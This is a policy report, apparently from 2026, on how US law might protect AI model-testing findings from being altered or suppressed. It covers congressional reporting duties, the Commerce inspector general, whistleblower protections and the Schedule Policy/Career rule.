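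The ruling concerns removal, and the Court did not decide whether Congress can require an office to report to it directly. The ruling changes little for the Pentagon's test director, whom the president could already dismiss. It matters more for the NTSB, whose members have the same kind of protection that Slaughter lost. The Court left a possible exception for an agency that "exercises no part of the executive power", as quoted in National Law Review's *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey's Executor* (2026). The NTSB may not qualify. Although it can only recommend safety measures, it also hears appeals from pilots whose licences the government has suspended or revoked, and the Court treats deciding such cases as executive work.

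GAO has a stronger legal position. The Supreme Court majority wrote that Congress may create independent agencies "to assist it with its functions", as quoted in Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump's dismissal powers*. The Court had already accepted in *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976) that officials chosen by Congress could investigate and inform, but not enforce the law. On that basis, Congress could probably set up an AI testing team inside GAO. The team would depend on developers' consent, as CAISSI does, and might find it harder to get classified information from the security agencies.

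An independent testing commission outside Congress might have to give up either its power to demand access to models or its protection from dismissal. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Supreme Court considers an agency to be exercising executive power when it "executes" a congressional mandate against private parties. A commission that tests models by agreement and publishes the results hardly does that. If it could order a developer to hand over a model, it would probably be exercising executive power, and the president could then fire its members at will. The exception for agencies without executive power may also be narrow. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reports that Roberts named only courts and the Federal Reserve as examples.

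### How well does the objection hold up?

The 2008 opinion acknowledges that the Supreme Court has never ruled on direct reporting. Lawyers who work for the president wrote the opinions against it, and those opinions do not bind judges.

Congress has also kept passing such laws. In 1982 the Office of Legal Counsel wrote that it knew of no concurrent reporting duty on an agency under the president's direct control. The following year Congress created the post of Pentagon test director, whose annual report now goes to the defense secretary and Congress concurrently. In June 1998 the Justice Department wrote to the chairmen of the two tax committees, urging them to delete a clause almost identical to the privacy officer's. The opinion that mentions this letter doesn't name the bill, but weeks later Congress passed an IRS reform law containing the Taxpayer Advocate's clause. If that was the bill,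 Congress ignored the objection, and the reports have gone out ever since. This long practice helps Congress's case but doesn't settle it, because an administration may tolerate such a law until a report does the administration real harm.

A law limited to test results would be easier to defend than one covering policy advice. The 1982 opinion relied heavily on the president's role in preparing budgets and proposing legislation, and an inspector who reports 12 successes in 50 attempts isn't recommending any measure. A 1996 opinion suggested that courts "might uphold" a reporting duty on an agency with "limited, domestic, and purely statutory duties", though the 2008 opinion denies that this was an endorsement. CAISI does not currently fit that description, since Congress has given it no statutory duties and the administration increasingly treats its work as national security.

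*Slaughter* suggests another reply. If the president can dismiss the official who signs a report, he keeps the control that the Court considers essential, and Congress can more easily argue that a reporting duty leaves him in charge. The Congressional Research Service also notes that the Court has never questioned Congress's power to set general procedures for how agencies do their work, though a court might treat a rule for a single office differently because it is less general. The drawback for the inspector is that this reply relies on the president's power to punish an official for obeying the reporting law.

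The immediate danger is that an administration would quietly decline to comply. The Department of Homeland Security did at least announce its policy in 2008, because another law required it to. The Pentagon's wording would probably meet less resistance than the Taxpayer Advocate's, because it lets the secretary answer the report openly and does not forbid him to see a draft, but it would give inspectors less protection while they were writing.

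### Would Congress do anything with the reports?

Congress can be very slow to act on the Taxpayer Advocate's proposals. In 2016 the Advocate asked for independent lawyers and the right to submit briefs in court cases that affect taxpayers. Eight years later, the office was still asking for the right to submit briefs (Taxpayer Advocate Service, 2024). But a House subcommittee did hold a hearing on lessons from the Advocate's work (House Ways and Means Committee, *IRS Reforms*), and in 2019 Congress passed a tax administration law that included several of the Advocate's proposals.

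For AI, a delay of even a few months could make a finding useless for the release it concerned. The government may have a model for 30 days, and Congress rarely passes a law that quickly. A committee could still call the commerce secretary to a hearing or ask the developer questions. Over time, unedited reports would show legislators whether officials kept overriding their inspectors.

Committees are also partisan. The majority party chooses the chair, who normally decides whether to hold a hearing. A chair from the president's party might leave an embarrassing report unread. One from the other party might present the 24 percent as proof of imminent catastrophe and leave out the margin of error. Legislators can also pressure inspectors, especially if a large developer employs people in their state.

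Sending a report to several committees reduces the risk that one chair will suppress it. The test director's reports go to four committees, where members of both parties can read them. A committee's senior minority member can also ask GAO to investigate. Concern about CAISI has come from both parties, as Republican senator Ted Budd's letter showed.

Developers who expected every result to reach four committees might share less with CAISSI, and inspectors would have even more reason to write bland reports to keep their access. Congress could limit the reporting duty to final findings and let the unit put trade secrets in a confidential annex. Similarly, if the annual report that the Pentagon's test director sends to Congress is classified, the director must send an unclassified version with it.

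## Can an inspector general protect a finding?

The Commerce Department already has a watchdog, the Office of Inspector General (OIG), that reports to Congress. According to its budget request (Commerce OIG, 2026), its authority covers all of the department's programs, including contracted work. CAISSI's inspectors can therefore take a complaint about a diluted finding outside their own management. The inspector general can investigate the complaint and tell Congress about it, but can't order anyone to correct the finding.

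### How the office works

Under the Inspector General Act of 1978, the president appoints a department's inspector general with the Senate's consent. The U.S. Code (2013) gives the office the job of keeping both the agency head and Congress "fully and currently informed" about problems. Only the secretary and the deputy secretary may supervise the inspector general. The current text, reproduced in FedLexGraph's *Inspectors General*, prohibits them from blocking an audit, investigation or subpoena. The heads of a few departments, such as Defense and Justice, can halt inquiries into certain sensitive matters, but the commerce secretary cannot.

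An inspector general has a right to the agency's records. In 2015 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that other laws could keep some records from its own inspector general. Congress overrode that opinion in 2016, and now only a law that expressly mentions inspectors general can limit their access. Inspectors general can also subpoena documents from companies, so an investigation could extend to a developer's emails with Commerce officials. But the Commerce inspector general can't force a developer's employee or a former official to testify.

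The Act forbids an inspector general from revealing the identity of an employee who complains, unless the employee consents or disclosure is unavoidable during the investigation. This protection is weak in a unit of a few dozen people. If only three inspectors worked on a test, their manager could probably guess which one had complained.

Inspectors general report to Congress twice a year through the agency head, who can add comments to the report but not change it. The Partnership for Public Service, a nonprofit that studies the federal workforce, sets out the timetable in *Oversight diminished*. The agency head receives the report by 30 April or 31 October, then has 30 days to send it to Congress and another 60 to make it public. If investigators confirmed in early April that someone had altered a finding, Congress might not read about it in the semiannual report until the end of November.

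The "seven-day letter" is much faster. Under the Act, as reproduced by OpenJurist, an inspector general must immediately report "particularly serious or flagrant problems, abuses, or deficiencies" to the agency head. The agency head must forward the report, with any comments, to the relevant committees of Congress within seven days. Inspectors general rarely use this power. In October 2019 the acting inspector general of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) used it to report that the administrator's chief of staff was refusing to cooperate with the office's inquiries.

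The inspector general decides what is serious or flagrant. Softening one adjective in an AI report would probably not qualify, but hiding evidence that a model could break into well-defended networks might.

Inspectors general usually have simpler ways to reach Congress. They must post finished audits and evaluations online within three days of giving them to the agency head, except for material the law keeps secret. They also talk to congressional staff directly. Commerce OIG's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026) mentions "numerous briefings" in the six months to March 2026. A briefing doesn't require a finding of flagrant abuse and can take place the same week.

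### What would happen to a complaint about an altered finding?

Suppose an editor has replaced the 24 percent success rate in the earlier hypothetical case with "limited capability under artificial conditions", and an inspector contacts the Commerce hotline. The Act lets an inspector general take employees' complaints about breaches of law or rules, mismanagement, abuse of authority, and substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety. A disagreement about wording doesn't obviously fit any of these. The complaint would have a better chance if the inspector supplied both versions, explained why the new one misleads readers, and said who ordered the change.

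OIG staff then decide whether to open an investigation, refer the complaint to the department's managers or take no action. In the six months to March 2026, the hotline received 477 contacts, of which 360 concerned the department's programs. Commerce OIG referred 142 to management and issued seven investigative reports. Some of those reports must have come from older complaints, so the figures don't give a success rate, but they suggest full investigations are unusual.

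If the OIG refers a complaint to NIST's management, it could reach the person who approved the edit, because Arvind Raman heads both CAISSI and NIST. The inspector should therefore tell the hotline staff at the outset which managers were involved.

If the OIG opens an investigation, its staff can collect the drafts, emails and test records and interview the people who handled them. They could probably establish who removed the number and when. They would find it harder to judge whether the change was technically justified, since that might require an outside expert in AI testing. The editor may have believed that 50 runs on a simulated network were too few to support any percentage.

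The investigators also need CAISSI to have kept its drafts. When Commerce auditors examined how the Census Bureau chose sites for a 2026 trial of the next census, the bureau couldn't document its judgments or methods, and the auditors couldn't verify the selection. Another audit, summarised on the page for Commerce OIG's *FY 2026 Audit of the Department’s Compliance with Geospatial Data Act Requirements*, found that officials running a broadband program had not kept some of the original data behind their funding decisions.

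The OIG could also treat the complaint as a reason to audit CAISSI's whole clearance process. An audit would take longer and might never determine who was at fault in the original case. But it could recommend that the unit keep every draft and record the reason for each substantial change, and those records would help with later findings too.

Whichever route it takes, the OIG can only recommend. It can't order CAISSI to restore the 24 percent, discipline the editor or stop the developer from releasing the model. The U.S. Code's *Government Organization and Employees* requires it to tell the attorney general if it has reasonable grounds to suspect a federal crime, but softening a report is rarely a crime. The inspector general could still quote the original number in the OIG's own report if the number wasn't classified or a trade secret. Congress would then have the finding even if CAISSI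 never corrected its version.

### What Commerce officials have done with the office's reports

Commerce OIG has handled a comparable case within the department. It investigated senior officials of the First Responder Network Authority (FirstNet), which oversees a national communications network for emergency services. It found that they had altered and withheld documents auditors requested, intimidated staff who spoke to the auditors, monitored employees' communications with the auditors and retaliated against an employee who cooperated. By August 2025 several of those involved had left the department.

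In a second FirstNet investigation, the OIG confirmed that a senior employee had retaliated against someone for giving it information. The employee resigned, and the department returned the complainant to a senior executive position, promoted them and removed the negative ratings from their file. Most of the NRC dissenters described earlier reported worse results. But the OIG had a strong reason to pursue the FirstNet officials, because they had obstructed its own audits. It had also followed FirstNet's contract problems for years, so its staff already knew the program.

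Managers can also decline to act on the OIG's findings. In November 2025, NIST told the office that, after an appeal, it had waived all of a debt connected with one of the office's earlier reports. The decision was NIST's to make, and it may have had good grounds.

Two Democratic senators, Maria Cantwell and Gary Peters, accuse the department of misusing its inspector general's work. In April 2025, NIST began withholding money from a program for small manufacturers, and the department repeatedly cited old inspector general findings to justify the decision. In a June 2026 letter, published in EIN Presswire's *Cantwell & Peters Seek GAO Audit into Secretary Lutnick’s Unauthorized Dismantling*, the senators wrote that the inspector general had told Democratic committee staff that the findings were not a proper basis for withholding the money. Their account comes from one side of a budget dispute.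 If it is accurate, the inspector general could contradict the department when congressional staff asked, but could not make it release the money.

The speed of investigations is a more basic limitation for AI. The EPA inspector general's inquiry into reprisals took more than three years. At that pace, an investigation would establish what happened to a finding long after the developer had released the model, though it might still deter officials from altering later findings.

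### Could the inspectors work for the inspector general?

Some proposals for independent "reporting to an inspector general" don't distinguish between two arrangements. In one, which the Act already allows, inspectors work for CAISSI and can complain to the inspector general when something goes wrong. In the other, the testing office would answer to the inspector general instead of to NIST, so that no political appointee at Commerce stood between the inspectors and Congress.

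The second arrangement conflicts with the Act, which lets an agency head transfer related functions to an inspector general but not "program operating responsibilities", the jobs the agency exists to do, such as issuing patents or forecasting the weather. Testing frontier models is CAISI's program. An inspector general who ran it would have to decide which models to test, negotiate access with developers and approve the reports. If an inspector complained that the inspector general had softened a finding to keep a developer cooperative, the inspector general, who would normally investigate such a complaint, would be its subject.

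Courts have enforced a similar boundary, under which an inspector general may check how well an agency does its work but may not take the work over. In *Truckers United for Safety v. Mead* (2001), a federal appeals court held that the Transportation Department's inspector general had no authority to investigate whether trucking companies were obeying safety rules, because that was the department's own job. By the same reasoning, the Commerce inspector general could hire experts to repeat one of CAISI's tests during an audit of CAISI, but could not routinely test models in its place.

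Congress could write an exception into the law, but it would then need to find someone else to oversee the testing program, and it would be giving a technical job to an office that employs mainly auditors and investigators. A more modest rule could require CAISSI to send the inspector general both the inspectors' original version of each finding and the version its managers cleared. The inspector general would not have to approve or even read them. But investigators could compare the two versions if anyone complained, and an official who wanted to rewrite a finding would know that they could not alter the inspector general's copy of the original.

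### The dismissals of January 2025

All of this depends on an inspector general who is willing to embarrass the administration. On 24 January 2025, four days after returning to office, President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general. They received identical emails citing "changing priorities", according to Particle.news' *Judge Rules Trump Violated Law in Firing Inspectors General, Declines Reinstatement*.

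A president may dismiss an inspector general for almost any reason but must first explain the decision to Congress. The older text of the *IG Act of 1978* on IGnet already required written reasons at least 30 days before the removal. When Trump removed inspectors general during his first term, he said little more than that he had lost confidence in them. Congress responded in 2022 by requiring "detailed and case-specific reasons", as Law & Crime reports. The notice period gives legislators time to object and the inspector general time to finish urgent work or hand it over.

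When Trump dismissed inspectors general in January 2025, he gave Congress neither the notice nor the reasons required by law. Eight of them sued in February (the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse summarises the case in *Storch v. Hegseth*). On 24 September Judge Ana Reyes found it "obvious" that the president had broken the law, according to Law360's *STORCH et al v. HEGSETH et al* (2025), but she refused to reinstate the inspectors general.

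A court normally orders reinstatement at this stage only if the plaintiffs would otherwise suffer harm that money can't repair. Reyes reasoned that Trump could put the inspectors general back, give Congress proper notice and dismiss them again 30 days later. Bloomberg Law's *Inspectors General Fired by Trump Denied Order to Resume Work* (2025) quotes her conclusion that their "inability to perform their duties for 30 days is not irreparable harm". She did not need to decide whether the notice rule was constitutional, and the Supreme Court's 2026 decision on presidential removals has since strengthened the administration's argument that it isn't.

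The case continued over possible compensation, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse still listed it as ongoing in August 2026. Even if the plaintiffs are compensated, the president will have removed them when he wanted to. The ruling treats the 30 days as something the inspectors general lost. Congress also lost its chance to question the removals before they happened, and compensation would not restore that chance.

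The administration can fairly reply that inspectors general have never had tenure. Ronald Reagan dismissed all of them when he took office in 1981, though he later rehired some. A president who distrusts an inspector general may also pay less attention to that office's reports. But Reagan acted before Congress required any notice, and an inspector general deciding whether to investigate a cabinet secretary today has to consider the dismissal of those 17 colleagues.

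### Replacements, staff and money

The administration has since filled some of the vacancies. In December 2025 the Senate confirmed Thomas Bell as inspector general of the health department, replacing one of those dismissed. Bloomberg Law's *Trump’s Pick for Health Department Watchdog Confirmed by Senate* (2025) reports that Democrats called him a partisan and argued that the post wasn't legally vacant, because Trump had never given Congress the required notice. The Act requires presidents to choose inspectors general for their integrity and ability, without regard to party, but leaves enforcement to the Senate.

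The Partnership for Public Service also found that inspectors general were conducting less oversight as their staffs shrank, and that their semiannual reports were reaching the public later. It attributes part of the delay to the 43-day government shutdown in the autumn of 2025. Outsiders can't tell whether a particular report was late because the inspector general took too long to write it or because the agency head held it up.

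Inspectors general have some protection in the budget process. The president's budget must show how much each of them asked for, and they can warn Congress if the proposed amount would seriously hamper their work. The National Transportation Safety Board has a similar arrangement. These protections don't stop the White House from withholding money that Congress has approved. In October 2025 the White House budget office held back funds for the council that supports inspectors general across the government, and several of their websites went offline.

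### Who holds the Commerce post?

Duane Townsend runs the Commerce OIG without Senate confirmation. He signed as acting inspector general in December 2025, but by the spring of 2026 he was using the title "Performing the Duties of Inspector General", possibly because federal law limits how long anyone can hold an acting title. The vacancy predates the January 2025 dismissals. Jill Baisinger, an earlier acting inspector general, signed for the office in Commerce OIG's *Statement of the Top Management and Performance Challenges* (2024) in October 2024, under President Biden.

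A temporary head is easier to replace than a confirmed one, because the president can nominate someone else without dismissing anyone. Townsend may therefore have less freedom than a confirmed inspector general to challenge the secretary. Still, the office closed both FirstNet investigations under his leadership, and it has announced a review of how the department oversees exports of advanced computing chips.

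In a letter of 2 December 2026, Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, asked Townsend to extend the chip review to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's own conduct (House Science Committee Democrats, *Ranking Member Lofgren Urges Commerce IG to Investigate Trump Administration Conflicts*, 2026). Among other things, she wants to know whether Lutnick told a subordinate to intervene in an investigation on behalf of Nvidia, the chip maker. Townsend doesn't have to agree, but his answer will give some indication of how his office would treat a complaint that the secretary had interfered with an AI finding.

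### Has the office examined the government's AI testing?

The Commerce OIG has no known published audit or investigation of CAISI's model testing. Its *Office of Audit and Evaluation FY 2026 Work Plan* (March 2026) lists 23 projects, none involving CAISI. The two that concern NIST examine how it or its partners spend public money. Laws or special funding require 11 of the 23, which limits the auditors' choice of projects.

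Commerce OIG's *Top Management and Performance Challenges Facing the Department of Commerce* (2025) warns about the department's own use of AI and faults the patent office for having no measurable way to tell whether its AI tools work. Its discussion of NIST concentrates on the institute's decaying buildings.

The closest technical work is a May 2026 report on the NIST database of known software security flaws. According to ExecutiveGov, the auditors found that NIST lacked a sustainable way to process new entries and could not clear its backlog without major changes. The auditors can evidently assess a specialised NIST program, but they were judging its planning and management. A dispute over a model's success rate would be harder for them to assess.

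CAISI may be too small to attract the OIG's attention. Its annual appropriation of $10 million is less than a tenth of one percent of the department's budget, and auditors looking for waste start with larger sums. The OIG may also have inquiries under way that it hasn't announced. But according to its work plan, it considers requests from Congress and tips to its hotline when choosing projects, and the three letters in which legislators complained about CAISI in the summer of 2026 all went to the administration rather than the inspector general.

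The OIG could also lose access to the place where officials handle the findings. On 12 October 2026 the news site The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross. A senior Commerce official told The Information that Lutnick had invited both men about six months earlier to help manage the unit. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with Commerce.

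The White House has no inspector general, and the Commerce inspector general has a right only to Commerce records. If someone at the White House changed a finding, the Commerce inspector general could establish from Commerce files what the inspectors had sent, but would have no right to the White House records that showed who changed it.

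## Is an inspector who calls a model unsafe protected from reprisal?

An inspector general can investigate who altered a finding, but the inspector who complained may lose their job before the investigation ends. The inspector's main legal protection is the Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989, which Congress strengthened in 2012. The Act forbids managers to punish federal employees for certain disclosures, but it probably doesn't protect an inspector who calls a model unsafe without giving the evidence.

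### What the Act covers

*Title 5* of the U.S. Code currently protects a disclosure that an employee reasonably believes is evidence of illegality, a breach of official rules, abuse of authority, serious mismanagement or waste of public money, or "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". The disclosure is protected even if the employee is wrong, as long as a disinterested observer who knew the same essential facts could reasonably have reached the same conclusion.

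Protection doesn't depend on the employee's motive, or on whether the employee made the disclosure to a supervisor or an outsider, aloud or in writing, on duty or off. Employees whose main job is to investigate and disclose wrongdoing must also prove that the manager acted in reprisal if they made the disclosure as part of their normal duties. That rule probably doesn't apply to AI inspectors, who mainly investigate models, though an agency's lawyers might argue otherwise.

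The Act also covers punishments milder than dismissal, including a poor performance rating, a lost bonus, an unwanted transfer or a significant change in duties. Moving an inspector from testing models to arranging meetings could qualify. Revoking a security clearance falls under separate rules.

Since 2012 the Act has excluded from protection communications about "policy decisions that lawfully exercise discretionary authority". An inspector who writes that the government should have asked a developer to wait another month is disagreeing with a policy decision. The exclusion doesn't apply if the employee reasonably believes that the disclosure is evidence of one of the wrongs or dangers the Act lists.

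### The Park Police chief

The leading case on public danger concerns Teresa Chambers, chief of the United States Park Police. In late 2003 she told a Washington Post reporter and a congressional staff member that her force lacked the money and officers to keep the public safe. The Interior Department put her on leave within days and dismissed her in July 2004.

The Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals, at first treated Teresa Chambers's warnings as a policy dispute. It held that the Whistleblower Protection Act protected them only if no reasonable person could defend the policy. The Federal Circuit rejected that approach in *Chambers v. Department of Interior* (2008). It found that the board had borrowed a test meant for gross mismanagement, and that a warning about public danger needs its own test even when it also criticises a policy.

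The court applied its test in a second ruling in *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (Dyk, 2010). Judges should consider how likely the harm is, how soon it may happen, and how serious it would be. A danger that could cause harm only under "speculative or improbable conditions" does not count.

Chambers had told the reporter that traffic accidents had increased on a parkway that often had two officers on patrol instead of the recommended four. The court held that the Act protected this statement because accidents are a serious harm, they had already increased, and she had identified a specific cause. Her expertise in public safety also made her belief more reasonable.

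The court did not protect Chambers's statement that she had asked for $8 million more in the next budget. She argued that the figure was part of a larger warning about underfunding, but the court considered it separately and found that it disclosed no specific danger. She had also said there were not enough officers to protect Washington's green spaces. The two board members had disagreed about that vaguer remark, and the court did not settle the question.

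The board ordered her reinstatement in January 2011, more than seven years after she spoke to the reporter.

### Three statements about a model

Suppose an inspector asks an unreleased model ten times for help with a named attack on hospital computer networks, and the model gives working help six times. The inspector's superior then deletes the result from the report. The inspector could describe this in three ways.

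| Statement | Main strength | Main weakness | Would the Act protect it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "This model is unsafe" | The inspector's expertise | Names no particular harm, victim or time | Probably not |
| "This model gave working help with a named attack in 6 of 10 trials" | Specific evidence of a serious danger | The harm depends on a private company and an attacker | Possibly |
| "My superior deleted that result" | Describes what an official did | The deletion must break a rule or lead to another listed wrong | Probably, if the inspector can show that link |

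"This model is unsafe" gives the board almost nothing to assess under the *Chambers* test. Without an agreed threshold, it may also sound like an opinion about how much risk the government should accept. Detail elsewhere in the report may not fix the problem, since Chambers failed with a similar argument about her budget figure.

The second statement is much stronger. With only ten trials, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 31 to 83 percent, but even the low end is alarming for an attack on hospitals. For an attack to happen, somebody would still have to get the released model, defeat any safeguards that the developer had removed for the test, and choose a target. The agency could call that chain of events speculative. The inspector would have a better answer if the release were a week away and other tests had shown that the safeguards were easy to defeat.

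A warning can be protected before any harm has happened. Dyk cites a designer of military body armour who warned that real mines were far more powerful than the threat he had been told to design against. The board protected his warning because he had described in detail why soldiers would probably be killed or maimed. An inspector's test record could provide the same kind of detail.

Another difficulty is that the Act concerns the government's conduct, but a private company built the model. The disinterested observer must be able to conclude that "the actions of the Government" are evidence of the danger. The board has protected some disclosures about outsiders when they also involved the government's interests or reputation, for example because the agency supervised the outsider's work. CAISSI tests models by agreement and can't stop a release, so its link to the danger is weaker. An inspector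 could reply that the government knew of the danger and failed to warn anyone, or was about to use the model itself. It is hard to predict which argument would win.

This difficulty does not arise with the third statement, because the superior is a government official. The 2012 amendments also expressly address censorship, which they define as "any effort to distort, misrepresent, or suppress research, analysis, or technical information". Deleting the six successes could easily fit that definition.

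The inspector must also reasonably believe that the censorship involves or will cause a breach of a law or rule, an abuse of authority, a public danger or another of the listed wrongs. A breach of the department's scientific integrity policy might qualify, since the board has read "rule" broadly. Proving that the deletion would cause a public danger could be harder, because the developer might have released the model whatever the report said. If the superior had only moved the number to a confidential annex, an inspector who reasonably believed it had been deleted would still have a claim.

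The law separately protects employees who lawfully give information to an inspector general or the Office of Special Counsel, a federal agency that investigates reprisals. This protection applies whether or not the information meets the *Chambers* test. An inspector who can say only that a model seems unsafe would therefore be safer telling an inspector general or the Special Counsel's office than telling a reporter.

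### Talking to Congress

Federal employees have had a legal right to give Congress information since 1912, but that right came with no enforcement procedure of its own. In practice, an inspector who suffers reprisal relies on the Whistleblower Protection Act. The Act protects employees who tell Congress or its committees about wrongdoing or public danger, with conditions for classified material.

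Agencies also can't enforce a secrecy agreement that stops employees from reporting such matters to Congress, the Office of Special Counsel or an inspector general. Every government secrecy agreement must state that it doesn't override employees' whistleblower rights.

These rights don't ensure that the conversation will stay private. The House staff member told Chambers's supervisor what Chambers had said. One of the six charges against Chambers was improper communication with that staff member about the budget, though the department failed to prove it.

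### What the inspector has to prove

The inspector must show that they probably made a protected disclosure and that it contributed to the punishment, though it doesn't have to be the main reason. If the manager knew about the disclosure and acted soon afterwards, that can be enough to show it contributed.

The agency must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have done the same thing anyway. This is a higher standard than the employee has to meet. The board considers how strong the agency's reasons were, how much motive the officials had to retaliate, and how the agency treats similar employees who aren't whistleblowers.

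The official who dismissed Chambers, for example, testified that three charges together justified her removal and that without them he would probably have proposed a suspension. The court later threw out one of the three. The board therefore had to reconsider whether he would have dismissed her on the remaining charges, which were the other two and a charge of failing to follow the chain of command.

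CAISSI might find it fairly easy to give another explanation for a reprisal, because it is small, its funding is uncertain, and officials have repeatedly changed its role. If it abolished an inspector's post during a reorganisation, the inspector would have to look for evidence that the reorganisation was aimed at them. A series of good appraisals and a dated copy of the original finding would help.

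### Where a complaint goes, and how long it takes

An employee normally takes a reprisal complaint first to the Office of Special Counsel. Under the provisions published on GovInfo, the office can investigate, ask the board to suspend a punishment, and seek a remedy for the employee or discipline for the manager. It can also forward an employee's disclosure to the head of the agency concerned, who in CAISI's case is the commerce secretary. If the office finds the disclosure sufficiently credible, the agency head must investigate and report back.

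If the office doesn't act, the employee can take the case to the Merit Systems Protection Board on their own. One of the board's administrative judges hears it first, and either side can then ask the board's members, whom the president appoints, to review the decision. The board can order the agency to reinstate the employee and compensate them for lost wages and other losses, but it can't order the agency to restore a deleted finding.

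| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| Complaint to the Office of Special Counsel | The office may decline a complaint about something more than three years old |
| The office's decision on whether reprisal probably occurred | 240 days, unless the employee agrees to wait longer |
| First suspension of a punishment by the board | 45 days, which the board can extend |
| Employee's own appeal to the board | After 120 days without action by the office, or within 65 days of its letter closing the case |
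| Direct appeal against a dismissal, for employees who have that right | 30 days |
| Appeal from the board to a federal court | 60 days |

The 30-day limit is easy to miss. An inspector who has just lost their job must decide quickly whether to appeal directly or go to the Office of Special Counsel first, and choosing one route can rule out the other.

### How often do whistleblowers win?

No official figure clearly shows how often reprisal complaints succeed. In the years before 2025, the Office of Special Counsel typically received several thousand complaints a year about all kinds of prohibited personnel practices and reported a few hundred favourable outcomes, which suggests a rate of roughly one in ten. However, the complaints include matters such as nepotism, and the favourable outcomes include settlements in which nobody admitted wrongdoing. Many of the unsuccessful complaints presumably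 had no merit.

The board's figures are limited in a different way because many appeals end without a ruling on whether reprisal took place. The board dismisses many because the employee missed a deadline, filed in the wrong place or didn't describe a protected disclosure. Other employees settle before a decision.

Supporters of the 2012 amendments counted only three wins for whistleblowers in more than 200 Federal Circuit decisions since 1994. Congress has since overturned several of that court's restrictive interpretations and allowed other appeals courts to hear these cases, so the old count is weak evidence of an inspector's chances today. That record is why lawyers tell employees to keep copies of everything they are allowed to keep.

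### How the inspector's job status matters

An ordinary career civil servant at CAISSI has the fullest protection. Inspectors at the National Security Agency, which now runs the classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities, have much less because the Act excludes intelligence agencies, so they have to rely on separate rules for intelligence staff. The president can also exclude other units whose main function is foreign intelligence or counterintelligence, but must do so before the punishment takes place.

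The Act protects probationary employees from reprisal, and agencies must tell new staff about this protection within 180 days. But most probationers can't appeal an ordinary dismissal to the board, so to challenge a dismissal they have to prove that whistleblowing contributed to it. Their position looked especially weak after the government dismissed about 25,000 of them in early 2025. A court found those dismissals wrongful, but in August 2026 the government asked an appeals court to reverse that finding and argued that the workers were "simply out of luck", according to Law360's *25K Workers 'Out Of Luck'*.

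Inspectors on fixed-term appointments generally have the same protection as permanent employees during their term. A manager can still get rid of one by letting the appointment expire. Refusing to renew it as punishment for a disclosure may break the law, but the inspector must show that the agency would otherwise have renewed it.

The Whistleblower Protection Act's coverage of secondees is less clear. Someone on loan from another federal agency remains a federal employee, but a university researcher on loan may stay on the university's payroll and count as a federal employee only for limited purposes, mostly ethics rules. The university could probably recall that researcher in reprisal without violating the Act. An agency could avoid this uncertainty by giving secondees temporary federal appointments.

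A separate law, which Congress made permanent in 2016, protects contractors' employees who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, or certain abuses connected with a federal contract. It covers reports to a member of Congress, an inspector general, the Government Accountability Office, the federal official who oversees the contract, or a manager at their company who is responsible for investigating misconduct, but not reports to journalists.

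Contractor employees have three years to complain to the agency's inspector general, who normally has 180 days to investigate. The agency head then decides whether to order a remedy. If the agency head refuses, or 210 days pass without an order, the employee can sue the company in federal court and ask for a jury. For an evaluator working on a CAISI contract, the commerce secretary would again decide first.

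Unlike the Whistleblower Protection Act, this law doesn't mention the government's actions in its wording on public danger, so an evaluator who reported the six successful trials could have a stronger claim than a civil servant who reported them. But the law only protects the evaluator from their employer. CAISSI could still decline to renew the company's contract, and the company might then have no work for the evaluator.

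### The new category for policy staff

A career inspector could also lose the Act's protection without changing jobs. The Act does not cover posts of a "confidential, policy-determining, policy-making, or policy-advocating character", which in practice were mainly political appointments. In January 2025 President Trump revived a plan from his first term to apply that description to career staff, in a new category called Schedule Policy/Career.

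The Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, issued the final rule on Schedule Policy/Career, a category of federal employees, in February 2026. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Schedule Policy/Career* (2026), employees in the category lose their right to appeal a dismissal to the Merit Systems Protection Board. The administration interprets the category broadly to cover work with non-public policy proposals. Read literally, that could include an inspector who helps draft unpublished guidance for developers.

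Executive Order 14410 moved the first staff into Schedule Policy/Career on 3 June. Bednar (2026), in *Inside the Implementation of Schedule Policy/Career*, counts about 8,000 employees in more than 4,800 positions. OPM's director said that 97 percent of the positions were at or above the top grade of the main federal pay scale. But the list also includes scientists, such as epidemiologists at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Bednar expects the administration to add more positions.

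*Implementing Schedule Policy/Career in the Excepted Service* (Federal Register, 2026) lists only policy advisers at NIST. It doesn't identify their units, so some could work at CAISSI. Staff who only test models don't match any of the listed titles, though a later order could add them. Under OPM's rule, only the president can move a post into Schedule Policy/Career, so it is difficult for a manager to reclassify one troublesome inspector.

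Staff in the new category can't take a reprisal complaint to the Office of Special Counsel. Instead, OPM (2026) makes their own agencies responsible for enforcing the ban on reprisal. Defense One (2026) reports that complaints go to the agency's general counsel. At Commerce, that official is a political appointee who works for the secretary.

OPM's director, Scott Kupor, denies that whistleblowers have lost their rights. "The whistleblower protections are there," he said, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Eases Path to Firing Federal Workers in Landmark Rule*. OPM has given agencies a model policy that forbids reprisal. In Federal News Network's *Trump administration advances plan to strip job protections from career federal employees* (2026), OPM officials said that employees who believe they have faced retaliation can still go to court. It isn't clear what claim a whistleblower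 would bring, because the Act sends complaints to the Office of Special Counsel and the board instead of directly to a judge.

The administration has a reasonable complaint about the old system. The executive order cites surveys in which barely two-fifths of federal supervisors believed they could remove someone for serious misconduct, and only a quarter believed they could remove a seriously poor performer. But making dismissals easier doesn't require an agency to rule on reprisal complaints against itself. National Law Review's *The Fox is Now Guarding the Hen House* (2026) also objects that agencies don't have to adopt OPM's model policy, so the procedure may differ from one agency to the next.

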